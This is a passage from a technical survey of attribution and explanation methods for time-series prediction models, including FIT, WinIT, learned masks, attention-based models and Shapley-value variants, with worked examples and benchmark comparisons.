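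FIT depends heavily on its generator. When Tonekaboni and colleagues instead filled the gaps on artificial data by carrying the last value forward or using the mean, AUPRC fell from 0.15 to 0.03. The probability that a truly important cell outranked an unimportant one (AUROC) fell from 0.72 to 0.53 and 0.48, about what guessing would give. Modelling dependence over time does not always help, though. *DynSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for models that update a patient's whole survival curve, and its time-aware version recovered time-dependent features better than marginal replacement for only one of two leading models.

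Computation grows with the number of cells, draws and window steps. For 48 hourly steps and 28 variables, FIT with three draws needs 48 × 28 × 3 = 4,032 model runs, and WinIT with a window of 10 needs about 36,500. Tonekaboni and colleagues measured 353 seconds for FIT on 200 patients and 126 for Integrated Gradients.

### Explaining the change between two chosen times

FIT compares neighbouring time steps, but a doctor returning to a patient wants to know what has changed since the last visit. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*. Their alert fires when a patient's predicted risk of dying in hospital rises by at least half, to 0.2 or more. The explanation covers the period from an earlier time $t_0$ to the alert at $t_1$.

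Their simplest method feeds the model one test result at a time and credits each result with the change in predicted risk when it arrives. The credits add up to the total rise in predicted risk, but they are noisy. Hardt and colleagues reduce the noise by penalising jumps in the prediction during training, so the model must be retrained.

Another of their methods, temporal Integrated Gradients, replaces every reading after $t_0$ with the last one before it. For temperatures of 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 °F at noon, 1, 2 and 3 pm, and a last visit ($t_0$) at 1:30, the replacement series is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Like ordinary Integrated Gradients, it can still credit a reading in a range where the risk has levelled off, such as a temperature that has risen from 98 to 102 °F.

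The scores add up to the difference between the current predicted risk and the risk the model would predict if every new result had repeated the old one. This difference can be larger or smaller than the rise in risk since $t_0$, because the replacement series keeps the times at which staff took measurements. Hardt and colleagues note that a test often exists because a doctor was worried. If the model responds to the presence of more tests, the scores leave that part of the rise unexplained. Hardt and colleagues also used one model to raise the alerts and others to explain them, and concede that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

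Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, object that FIT and WinIT do not show whether a reading raises or lowers the prediction and are too slow for a hospital ward. DeltaSHAP computes signed Shapley values for the newest readings only. It removes a reading by carrying the previous value forward, and averages over 25 random orders. In their timing it took 0.02 seconds, against 0.12 for FIT and 0.30 for WinIT. But DeltaSHAP explains the gap between the output with the new readings and the output without them, which can differ from the change since the previous step. For the delayed spike, both outputs are 0.9 at step 7, so there is no gap to divide among the readings, although the risk has just jumped by 0.8.

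Delta-XAI instead explains the change in the prediction, by applying an existing attribution method to the model's output for the window ending at $T_2$ minus its output for the window ending at $T_1$. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed replacement, this gives the same scores as explaining each output separately and subtracting. The change is then the credit for new readings, plus the change in credit for readings in both windows, minus the earlier credit for readings that dropped out.

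Suppose a model averages the last two readings, with a replacement value of 0. When the window moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 1.5 to 2. The new 3 scores +1.5, the 1 scores 0 because it contributes 0.5 both times, and the departing 2 scores −1. An operator can therefore see when an alarm has eased only because a bad reading left the window. Subtracting two explanations is not valid for every method, and it gave almost useless results for Dynamask, a learned-mask method covered in the next section.

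### SWING

Delta-XAI also introduces SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), which starts from real earlier windows instead of zeros. Its path passes through the windows in between, so the model receives fewer unrealistic inputs. To explain a change from $T_1$ to $T_2$, SWING averages over two starting points, the windows just before $T_1$ and $T_2$, and subtracts the scores for $T_1$ from those for $T_2$.

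The forecaster that repeats the latest reading shows how this changes the scores. If the readings are 2, 1 and 3, the forecast moves from 1 to 3. Integrated Gradients from zero gives the new reading +3 and the previous one −1, while SWING gives them +1.5 and +0.5. Both pairs add up to the forecast's change of 2, but the previous reading's score has a different sign. Integrated Gradients compares the 1 with zero, so dropping it from the forecast counts as a decrease, whereas SWING also compares it with the 2 before it, so dropping it counts as an increase.

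The next table applies the methods to the delayed spike, assuming that the model responds to nothing else.

| Method | Credit for the spike at step 5 | Credit for readings at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0 | 1.76 nats for every variable |
| Change credited to the result that just arrived | 0 | 0.8 |
| DeltaSHAP | 0 | 0 |
| WinIT, for the prediction at step 7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients, change since step 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
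| Subtracted Integrated Gradients or SWING, change since step 6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Temporal Integrated Gradients gives the spike a nonzero score only if the period starts before the spike. If the period starts at step 6, the spike stays in the replacement series and gets a score of zero.

The ranking is less clear on real data. Kim and colleagues compared 15 methods on a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 24 hours. They removed the 50 highest-scored cells one by one and measured how much the output changed (higher is better). SWING scored 16.2, WinIT 12.3, Integrated Gradients 9.1 and FIT 2.7. On sepsis prediction, SWING still led with 1.96, but WinIT (1.10) fell below Integrated Gradients (1.54). The DeltaSHAP experiments used the same intensive-care task and type of network, but removed at most a quarter of the newest readings. FIT scored higher than WinIT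 there, 12.6 against 10.1. The tests also replaced removed readings with the previous value, which is close to the comparison built into SWING and DeltaSHAP and may favour them.

Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), who did not invent SWING, found less support for it. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, they compared it with four other methods on 50 temperature predictions from simulated datacentre sensors, and their test did not show it to be better. They also propose a way to run SWING less often, computing a new explanation only when the anomaly score departs from its running average, the inputs drift or the last explanation is too old.

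On the simulated sensors, this meant computing a new explanation at about 8% of steps for temperature and 5% for power, which cut the average time per step from 63 to 10 milliseconds. Between updates, the operator sees the previous explanation, labeled as old. On one public dataset of server measurements, a quarter of the anomalous events got no new explanation. Updating equally often but at regular intervals would have missed almost half.

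## Learned masks and models that produce their own explanations

The methods described so far compute each score by a fixed procedure, such as removing a reading or averaging a slope. With a learned mask, an algorithm instead adjusts the scores of all cells together until the readings it keeps reproduce the model's prediction. Other researchers change the model so that its own weights indicate which readings it used.

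### Two games for fitting a mask

A mask $M$ is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each cell. In most papers a 1 keeps the reading, a 0 substitutes the replacement value $\mu_{t,d}$, and a number in between mixes the two:

$$\tilde x_{t,d} = m_{t,d}\,x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\,\mu_{t,d}$$

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, describes two goals for fitting a mask, with names that come from earlier work on images. The preservation game keeps as little as possible while holding the prediction steady. The deletion game removes as little as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the original and the altered prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a cell, the objectives are

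$$\text{preservation:}\ \min_M\ \lambda\sum_{t,d} m_{t,d} + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big) \qquad \text{deletion:}\ \min_M\ \lambda\sum_{t,d} (1-m_{t,d}) - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The two games can produce different explanations for the same prediction. For example, two sensors might both read 1, with a replacement value of 0, and an alarm might output either the higher or the lower reading.

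| Alarm | Fewest readings that preserve the output | Fewest readings whose removal ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two | Either sensor | Both sensors |
| Lower of the two | Both sensors | Either sensor |

For the alarm that uses the higher of two sensor readings, a preservation mask keeps one sensor and blanks the other, and the starting values of the fit may decide which. The mask correctly identifies a reading that is enough for the alarm, but a technician who took it for a list of everything that matters would overlook the other sensor. The deletion game marks both sensors because it can remove them together, whereas occlusion gave both a score of zero because it removes only one at a time.

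### Dynamask and CGS-Mask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, brought the preservation game to multivariate series with a method called Dynamask. One of its standard replacements is a moving average of $2W+1$ values of the same variable, centred on the reading. A version for forecasting averages past values only. For each window, Dynamask solves

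$$\min_M\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big) + \lambda_a \big\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,d} \big|m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}\big|$$

- The error term is the squared difference between forecasts, or the cross-entropy between class probabilities.
- The size term sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with $r_a$, a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up a fraction $a$. This term fixes how many cells to keep and pushes every value towards 0 or 1. With four cells and $a = ¼$, the mask $(0.9, 0.1, 0, 0)$ has a penalty of 0.02. The mask $(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)$ adds up to the same total but has a penalty of 0.75.
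- The smoothness term charges for jumps over time. Three neighbouring cells kept in the middle of a window cost 2, while three scattered ones cost 6.

The algorithm runs the model on the mixed series, passes the gradient of the objective back to the mask, adjusts the mask and repeats. It therefore needs the model's gradients and must fit a new mask for every window.

The moving average retains part of each reading because its window includes that reading. For example, with $W = 1$ and a temperature trace of 37, 37, 39, 37, 37 °C, the model receives about 37, 37.7, 37.7, 37.7, 37 even if the mask drops every cell, and an alarm with a threshold of 37.5 °C still sounds. An empty mask would then be the best solution to the preservation game, although the alarm depends entirely on the spike.

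Crabbé and van der Schaar want mask values close to 0 or 1 because such masks are easier to read. But a nearly binary mask barely ranks the cells it keeps, which may be one reason mask methods score low in tests that delete the top-ranked cells one after another. A later section covers these tests.

CGS-Mask, the method of Lu and colleagues, is binary from the start. It works with strips, which are runs of consecutive steps in one variable, and plays the deletion game. In its convention, a 1 marks a reading to replace. A genetic algorithm does the search:

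1. Fill a grid with random masks, each made of several strips.
2. Alter the window with each mask, run the model and record how much the prediction changes.
3. Combine masks with neighbours in the grid that do at least as well, or randomly mutate or shift their strips.
4. After a set number of rounds, return the mask that changes the prediction most.

The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Removing a whole strip also helps because neighbouring readings can substitute for a single missing one. But the objective does not penalise mask size, so only the number and length of the strips limit how much of the window the mask covers.

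### Learning the replacement values

Enguehard objects that Dynamask's replacement values are fixed and local. Suppose a series spikes at regular intervals and only a larger spike at the end matters. Replacing an ordinary spike with a local average changes the series noticeably, so the model may react, which would make the spike seem important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement, but a local average can't produce one.

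Enguehard's method, which later papers call Extrmask, therefore trains a small recurrent network, $\mathrm{NN}$, together with the mask:

$$\min_{M,\,\mathrm{NN}}\ \lambda_1 \sum |m_{t,d}| + \lambda_2 \sum |\mathrm{NN}(x)_{t,d}| + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big), \qquad \tilde x = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot \mathrm{NN}(x)$$

Without the penalty on $\mathrm{NN}(x)$, the network could copy the original series, and the mask could drop every cell without adding to the loss. Enguehard sets both weights to 1, so on standardised data, keeping a reading of 0.5 adds 1 to the loss, while copying it adds only 0.5. The loss therefore still favours copying any reading within one standard deviation of the mean, and the mask then scores that reading as irrelevant. Training does not always lead to this copying, since in Enguehard's artificial test Extrmask recovered more of the informative cells than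 any of nine rivals.

ContraLSP, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, uses other samples to choose the replacement. Training pulls the replacement towards windows that differ from the one being explained and away from similar ones. If a patient has a fever overnight, the replacement resembles other patients' nights, which keeps it realistic while removing the evidence for the prediction. ContraLSP also builds its mask from gates that tend to open or close fully and change smoothly over time. Its scores depend on which samples count as different, which the analyst doesn't choose directly.

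### Masks that exploit the model's quirks

A mask that keeps only three cells may hold a prediction at 0.95 because those cells carry the evidence, or because the filled-in series happens to trigger the same output. Occlusion can also trigger an output by accident, but a fitted mask is more likely to, because the optimiser searches many altered series for one that gives the right output.

Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, respond by never showing the altered series to the original model. Their method, TimeX, trains an explainer across the whole dataset:

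1. A generator network assigns each cell a probability of being kept, which serves as its attribution. Training draws a binary mask from these probabilities.
2. A copy of the original model, which starts from the same weights, receives the masked window. Depending on the architecture, it ignores the dropped cells or gets random values with the usual mean and variance for each cell.
3. Training adjusts the generator and the copy until the copy's predictions relate to one another as the original's do. Windows that are similar in the original model's internal representation must also be similar in the copy's.

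The masks are binary because an intermediate value changes the shape of a series. Suppose a model's prediction depends only on which reading is largest, and the readings are 10 and 4. The mask $(0.5, 0.9)$ turns them into 5 and 3.6. The first reading is still the largest, so the prediction does not change, but the mask ranks the second reading as more important. When Queen and colleagues removed the binary step, the AUPRC for finding the diagnostic part of heart recordings fell from 0.47 to 0.40.

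After training, TimeX explains a new window in one forward pass. Zheng and colleagues found that Dynamask took about 4,000 times as long on a machine-fault dataset, not counting TimeX's training. But TimeX's explanation describes a retrained copy of the original model. The copy can also learn to classify from the mask itself. If the generator kept the first cell for every sick patient and the second for every healthy one, the copy could tell the classes apart by the position of the kept cell, whatever its value. Zheng and colleagues call this label leakage.

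TimeX++, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Zheng and colleagues extended in August 2026, returns to the original model and makes its input more realistic. It starts from the information bottleneck, a principle that seeks a part $X'$ of the window that carries little information about the whole window but much about the prediction $Y$:

$$\min_{X'}\ I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y)$$

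Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because mutual information is too hard to compute for long series, Zheng and colleagues replace $I(X;X')$ with a penalty on the mask and $I(X';Y)$ with the requirement that the original model make the same prediction. The generator described earlier fills in the masked window, and the result must stay close to a reference, the masked window with random draws in the gaps.

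The generator receives the whole window, including the dropped readings, so it could write them back into the series, as Extrmask's network could. The ablation results suggest that this is a real risk, since removing the term that ties the generated series to the reference lowered AUPRC from 0.891 to 0.194 on one artificial dataset and from 0.660 to 0.152 on heart recordings.

### Who decides how large the mask is

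With $a = 0.1$, Dynamask marks about a tenth of the cells whether the prediction depends on one reading or on half the window. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest fitting masks of several sizes and choosing the smallest that keeps the error below a threshold, which they call the extremal mask. In an artificial test where a third of the cells mattered, these masks marked 32% of cells, while Integrated Gradients marked 87%.

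The user still has to choose the threshold, and a fixed one works poorly for classifiers because cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the original prediction. For a window with predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, that minimum is 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every mask, even one that kept the whole input.

Enguehard drops the fixed mask size because tuning it means fitting many masks, but $\lambda_1$ then influences how many cells the mask keeps. TimeX and TimeX++ have a similar setting, a target probability $r$ of keeping each cell. Queen and colleagues use 0.5 and report that the results are stable for other values. At 0.5, the penalty does not favour small masks, since it is zero for a cell kept half the time and 0.69 for a cell that is always kept or always dropped. Irrelevant cells therefore drift towards 0.5, and a user could mistake that score for moderate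 importance. Zheng and colleagues present the penalty as a way to get sparse and definite masks. That description fits 0.1, the value they use for counterfactual series, better than 0.5, because the penalty is then 2.30 for a cell that is always kept and 0.11 for one that is always dropped.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a way to avoid choosing a single mask size. The user starts with a very small mask and enlarges it step by step. The order in which cells enter the mask gives a ranking of the cells, which a single binary mask does not provide.

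### Counterfactual series and why they look like noise

A counterfactual series is a copy of a window, changed as little as possible, that the model assigns to a different class. If the model classifies a patient as high risk, the counterfactual would ideally show a similar night that the model classifies as low risk, so that a doctor can see what would have had to be different.

The smallest change that alters a classifier's output often looks like noise. Suppose that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 standardised readings with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and that the class changes when the score falls by 1. Moving every reading by 0.02 in the right direction is enough, because 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, and this change would be too small to see on a plot. Changing only ten readings would require moving each by 2, which might look like a real event. But the squared distance of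 the ten-reading change is 100 times as large (40 against 0.4), so a search for the nearest counterfactual returns the small changes to every reading. A neural network behaves roughly like such a sum for very small changes.

Zheng and colleagues therefore allow changes only inside a mask. Their counterfactual is $X'' = X + M \odot E$, where one network chooses the binary mask $M$ and another chooses the change $E$. During training, a random series from the target class also contributes some variation. The table shows their results on heart recordings. Its last column is the average change per altered cell, calculated from the published averages.

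| Method | Reached the target class | Cells changed | Average change per altered cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |
| AB-CF | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| CONFETTI | 98% | 29% | 0.3 |
| M-CELS | 23% | 2% | 0.6 |
| TimeX++ | 85% | 8% | 3.0 |

CoMTE builds its counterfactuals from recordings of the target class. Here it altered every cell, so the result is effectively another recording. TimeX++ altered far fewer cells but changed each about ten times as much, and it failed in 15% of cases. Zheng and colleagues say their method gives lower distances and fewer changes than CoMTE and AB-CF, but on these recordings its mean squared change was 0.767, compared with 0.380 for CoMTE and 0.303 for AB-CF. Restricting which cells can change does prevent faint noise across the whole window, but these measurements don't show whether a doctor would recognise the large local changes as a plausible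 heartbeat.

Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they present the counterfactual as causal verification of the attribution. Their algorithm trains the mask extractor under a different objective in each mode, so the mask that bounds the counterfactual may differ from the one shown as the attribution. Even a shared mask would not always make this verification possible. For the alarm that takes the higher of two equal readings, a preservation mask keeps one sensor, and lowering that sensor's reading alone cannot turn the alarm off.

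### Explaining through a dictionary of patterns

A mask selects cells, but the evidence in a series often lies in a shape, such as a drift or a repeated spike. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, explain predictions through a learned dictionary of such patterns. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a window as a list of activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the window from that list:

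$$c = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(Dx + b), \qquad \tilde x = g(c)$$

Each row of the dictionary $D$ represents one pattern, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. In the experiments, the dictionary has about one and a half times as many patterns as the window has cells. To measure what a pattern contributes, the analyst sets its activation to zero, rebuilds the window and runs the original model on it. The decoder $g$ also produces masks over the cells, so the result can be compared with a heat map.

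A dictionary trained only to reconstruct the series learns patterns in the data, whether or not the model uses them. Oublal and colleagues therefore add three training terms. One requires the model to give the same output for the reconstructed window as for the original, another requires new combinations of patterns to be recovered after decoding and re-encoding, and a contrastive term separates the effects of different edits. On synthetic data, the plain autoencoder reached an AUPRC of 0.52 and the full method 0.74. Removing only the same-output term lowered the score to 0.53, so the other two terms add almost nothing without it.

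Because the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, it also applies to forecasting foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many series and then used on new ones. Oublal and colleagues tested it on two recent models, Chronos 2 and Toto, using temperatures from an electricity transformer and the body positions of long jumpers.

| Model | Data | TimeX++ AUPRC | TimeSAE AUPRC | TimeX++ output change | TimeSAE output change |
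|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos 2 | Temperatures | 0.611 | 0.729 | 1.68 | 2.05 |
| Chronos 2 | Long jumps | 0.589 | 0.718 | 1.61 | 1.99 |
| Toto | Temperatures | 0.598 | 0.715 | 1.63 | 1.98 |
| Toto | Long jumps | 0.578 | 0.706 | 1.57 | 1.92 |

TimeSAE leads in every row, but both measures have problems. AUPRC must be computed against a list of correct cells. The long-jump data have expert annotations, but temperature readings from an electrical transformer contain no planted pattern, so it is unclear what an AUPRC of 0.729 means there. The output change is the squared difference between the model's output for the original window and its output for a rebuilt window without the important patterns. A poor reconstruction would raise the output change even if the analyst removed no pattern.

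Oublal and colleagues also report that explanations from TimeSAE deteriorate less than those from competing methods when the data change. When they trained on one transformer station and tested on another, the output change fell by less for TimeSAE (0.03) than for TimeX++ (0.05), but AUPRC fell by more (0.100 for TimeSAE and 0.091 for TimeX++). They note that TimeSAE needs large, representative datasets and is sensitive to dictionary size and the degree of sparsity.

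Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a forecaster's internal activations to find the kinds of input pattern it responds to in general. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) switched off the internal features of an earlier Chronos model one at a time. The largest increases in forecast error came from a middle layer, where over 1,000 features responded to upward jumps in level and only 45 to seasonal patterns. This suggests that abrupt changes affect the forecasts more than seasonal patterns do, at least on the one collection of electricity data tested. Mishra labelled features by their correlation with artificial series, and 83% of them got no label. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) found much weaker effects in a small forecaster called PatchTST, where making the most active features five times stronger barely changed the forecasts. Yıldırım also cites evidence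 that sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features even in untrained networks. A label such as "level shift" therefore does not show that a model learned to use such shifts, and neither study identifies which input readings led to a particular forecast.

### Models whose structure is the explanation

RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues designed in 2016 for patients' medical records, computes its score as a weighted sum of the inputs. One recurrent network gives each time step $t$ an attention weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. Another determines a coefficient $w_{t,d}$ for each variable at that step. The score before conversion to a probability is

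$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{t,d} \alpha_t\, w_{t,d}\, x_{t,d}$$

Each cell's contribution is its term in the sum, so the contributions are signed and, with the constant $b$, add up exactly to the score. Computing them requires no replacement value. But the weights also depend on the readings, and the contributions don't show this influence. Suppose a model of this kind outputs the latest reading when the earlier one is positive, and otherwise shifts its attention away and outputs 0. For the window $(2, 1)$, the output is 1 and the contributions are $(0, 1)$. Changing the earlier reading to 0 would change the output to 0, even though that reading's contribution is zero.

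The Temporal Fusion Transformer (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2021) is a forecasting model with two sets of weights. One set sums to 1 across the variables at each time step. The other, the attention weights, sums to 1 across the time steps for each forecast horizon. In an ordinary transformer, several attention heads each compute their own weights and apply them to their own version of the data, so the average of those weights has no clear meaning. The heads in this model all share one version of the data, so the averaged weights describe them all.

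That table gives a separate profile of lags for each horizon, but the weights are unsigned and do not combine into one score per cell. A recurrent layer also mixes each step with earlier ones before the attention layer, so a high weight on Tuesday may reflect an event on Monday.

TimeSliver, a recent classifier, combines the raw series with a coarser symbolic version of it, in a representation where each segment of the window contributes linearly to the output. Its scores therefore come directly from the model's computation, without relying on attention weights. As with RETAIN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the scores explain only the model that produces them, so an analyst with another classifier already in use would have to replace it to get these explanations.

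### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, a study of text models. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient scores, and that very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, which does not produce a model that anyone could train. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

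The finding that different weights can give the same prediction matters especially for time series. If a model computes $\alpha_1 h_1 + \alpha_2 h_2$ and the internal states $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, any two weights that add up to 1 give the same output. Slowly changing signals often produce nearly equal neighbouring states, so attention weight can shift between time steps in a flat stretch with little effect on the forecast. Attribution scores have a similar problem with duplicate sensors.

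Few studies have tested attention as an explanation for time series. Crabbé and van der Schaar included RETAIN in an artificial test where exactly one of three variables mattered at each step. It had the lowest average precision of nine methods, 0.42, compared with about 0.33 for marking cells at random. Enguehard repeated the design and measured a precision of 0.645, but RETAIN recovered the smallest share of the informative cells of all ten methods. These results are weak evidence against attention as an explanation, because RETAIN's weights describe its own predictions, while the other methods explain a different recurrent network. A low score could mean that its weights are misleading, that it learned the task less well, or that it relied on other cells.

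An analyst who already uses an attention model can test its weights by replacing the readings at the steps with the highest weights, separately replacing those at an equal number of randomly chosen steps, and comparing the changes in output. If the changes are about the same, the weights are a poor guide to what that prediction depends on. In autocorrelated data, the analyst should replace whole stretches instead of single steps.

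## Shapley values for time steps, segments and forecasts

A fitted mask selects one set of readings, whereas the Shapley value averages a reading's effect over every possible set of the others, which takes a lot of computation. A window with 24 hourly steps of 14 weather variables has 336 cells and therefore $2^{336}$ subsets, a number with 102 digits. Researchers reduce the computation by scoring fewer, larger units, by explaining a simpler model in place of the real one, or by sampling.

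### Lumping old events together

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network used to detect when fraudsters have taken over a bank account. The network's input is the client's history of logins, transactions and settings changes, with one event per time step. In a sample of 1,000 histories that the network had flagged, the median length was about 139 events.

TimeSHAP builds on KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula with one weight per event to the outputs. The fit gives very small and very large subsets the most influence, and if it covered every subset, the weights would equal the Shapley values. Bento and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 subsets per explanation, enough to cover every subset of about 15 events. With longer histories, the scores depended heavily on which subsets were sampled, and their standard deviation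 over ten repetitions was 1.71 times their mean.

The remedy is to merge events that happened too long ago to matter:

1. Split the history into the latest event and everything older.
2. Treat the two parts as the only two players and compute the exact Shapley value of the older part. This needs the model's output for both parts, for each alone and for neither.
3. If the value is below a threshold, merge the older part into a single unit. Otherwise move the split one event further back and repeat.

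| Threshold | Median number of units left | Histories short enough for exact values | Standard deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Bento and colleagues chose 0.025. The scores still vary considerably at that setting, and the longest history keeps 1,130 units. The rule also checks only the total for the older part. If one old event raised the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, the total would be zero and the rule would put both in the merged unit.

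To score single cells, TimeSHAP first finds the events and variables with large scores, then gives individual scores only to the cells where they cross. It groups the other cells of each important event into one unit and does the same for each important variable. The merged old events form another unit, and all remaining cells form the last. With 60 events and 10 variables, of which two events and three variables matter, this leaves 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 units instead of 600 cells. The grouping assumes that every important cell lies in both an important event and an important variable, which fails if other cells in the same row or column cancel a cell's effect.

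In the bank's data, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score on average. In one flagged history, it contributed only 0.001 of a score of 0.84. Most of the credit went to a change of account settings four events earlier, followed by a login and a transaction, a sequence that fraud analysts know well. The attributions also showed that the network relied on the client's age, which led to the discovery of a defect when a later audit found more false alarms among older clients.

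### Groups as units

Other methods choose the units before computing any scores. WindowSHAP (Nayebi and colleagues, 2023) groups neighbouring time steps into blocks. Dividing 24 hours into eight three-hour blocks leaves $2^8 = 256$ subsets, few enough to evaluate them all. ShaTS (Franco de la Peña and colleagues, 2025) scores segments of each variable separately. GroupSegment-SHAP (Kim and Park, 2026) also merges statistically dependent variables.

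Removing a whole block of readings is faster than removing them one at a time, and it also keeps neighbouring readings from making up for a missing one. However, the block's single score hides differences between its readings. If one reading raises a forecast by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the block gets a score of zero.

Grouping also changes the credit of readings outside the group. Suppose an alarm outputs the highest of three sensor readings, and all three are equal. If the sensors are scored separately, each gets a third of the output. If the first two are grouped, the group gets half and the third sensor gets the other half. This doesn't happen with a linear model, because a group's value is the sum of its cells' values.

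### Does it matter where the cuts fall?

Cutting a series at fixed intervals can put a boundary in the middle of a heartbeat. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared equal-length segments with seven algorithms that detect natural boundaries, such as changes in level. They used four classifiers and five datasets, from hand gestures to the brightness of stars, and evaluated the explanations with two kinds of deletion test. Equal-length segments did as well as the alternatives or better in most cases, and they take almost no computation.

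The main exception was a neural network that classifies stars from 4,767 brightness readings each. Three of the algorithms cut these series into very long and very short segments. Whether those segments gave better explanations depended on the values the deletion test substituted for the removed readings, so the result is weak evidence for either side. The paper also concludes that the number of segments matters more than the algorithm. Its experiments vary the algorithm, the replacement value and the test, but not the number of segments on its own, so that conclusion has less support.

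Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing a segment's Shapley value equally among its readings, instead of copying the full value to each one, improved the test scores in the vast majority of cases, most of all where segments were uneven in length. Suppose a segment of 40 readings has a value of 0.4 and a segment of two readings has 0.2. Copying ranks the long segment first, and the copied scores add up to 16.4 instead of 0.6. Dividing gives 0.01 per reading in the long segment and 0.1 in the short one, which reverses the order. When segments are equal in length, dividing makes practically no difference.

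The study also compared two replacement series: all zeros, and the average of the training samples at each time step. They usually performed similarly, but for one classifier of hand movements, the average did better on one deletion test and zeros did better on the other.

Two newer methods try to choose segment boundaries more carefully. *ShapeX* (2025) learns short characteristic shapes during training, marks the stretches of a window that closely match one of them, and computes Shapley values for those stretches. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) cuts the series at statistical change points, then splits the highest-scoring segments again to see which part produces the effect. To limit computation, it treats the rest of the series as a single second player when scoring each segment, as TimeSHAP's merging rule does. Each score is then exact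 for its own two-player game, but the scores no longer add up to the output. If an alarm needs three segments together, each scores ½, for a total of 1½ instead of 1.

### Explaining a stand-in model

TsSHAP (Raykar and colleagues, 2023) trains a simpler tree-based model to imitate the forecaster and explains that model with TreeSHAP. The values are exact for this model, but how well they describe the forecaster depends on how closely the tree-based model imitates it, including on the altered inputs that a Shapley calculation creates.

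This loss can be large. Li and colleagues offer a version of NVExplain that adds a sparse linear approximation to make explanations easier to read. In their deletion test, a horizon passes if replacing the top-ranked lags changes the forecast enough, and clearly more than replacing control lags does. On all four datasets, a smaller share of horizons passed when the approximation was added. On weather data, the share fell from 96.3% to 72.1%.

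### TempShap: one value for every cell and horizon

Zhao and colleagues keep every cell as a separate player and sample the orders in which cells return to the window. TempShap's payoff is the forecast's accuracy. If $\hat y_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in $S$ keep their values and the rest take the training mean, then

$$v(S) = -(y - \hat y_S)^2$$

where $y$ is the value that actually occurred. A positive Shapley value means that the cell reduced the error, and a negative one means that it made the forecast worse.

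The algorithm starts with every cell replaced, restores the cells one by one in a random order and credits each with the resulting change in payoff. It then repeats this in reverse order and averages over several such pairs. For the weather data, one order takes 337 runs of the model instead of $2^{336}$. Each run returns the forecast for all horizons, so scoring 24 horizons separately takes no extra runs. This gives a table of 336 × 24 = 8,064 scores for one window and one target. Averaging their absolute values over the horizons shows when in the window a variable matters, and averaging them over a variable's time steps shows how its influence changes with the horizon.

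In every order, the credits add up to the difference between the payoff with all cells and the payoff with none, because each step starts where the last one ended. The total is therefore right even after a single pair, but the split between cells is only an estimate, except in one case.

### Why one order and its reverse suffice for a linear forecaster

In a linear forecaster, restoring cell $c$ changes the forecast by the same amount, $q_c$, whichever other cells are present. Let $e_0$ be the error with everything replaced, and let $Q_S$ be the sum of the changes from the cells already restored. Restoring $c$ then changes the payoff by

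$$(e_0 - Q_S)^2 - (e_0 - Q_S - q_c)^2 = 2e_0 q_c - q_c^2 - 2q_c Q_S$$

Only the last term depends on the order. Every other cell comes before $c$ in exactly one of the two orders, so the two values of $Q_S$ add up to $Q - q_c$, where $Q$ is the total over all cells. The average of the two credits is

$$\phi_c = 2e_0 q_c - q_c^2 - q_c(Q - q_c) = q_c(2e_0 - Q) = q_c(e_0 + e_1)$$

where $e_1 = e_0 - Q$ is the error of the real forecast. The order has dropped out, so every pair gives the same answer, and that answer must be the Shapley value.

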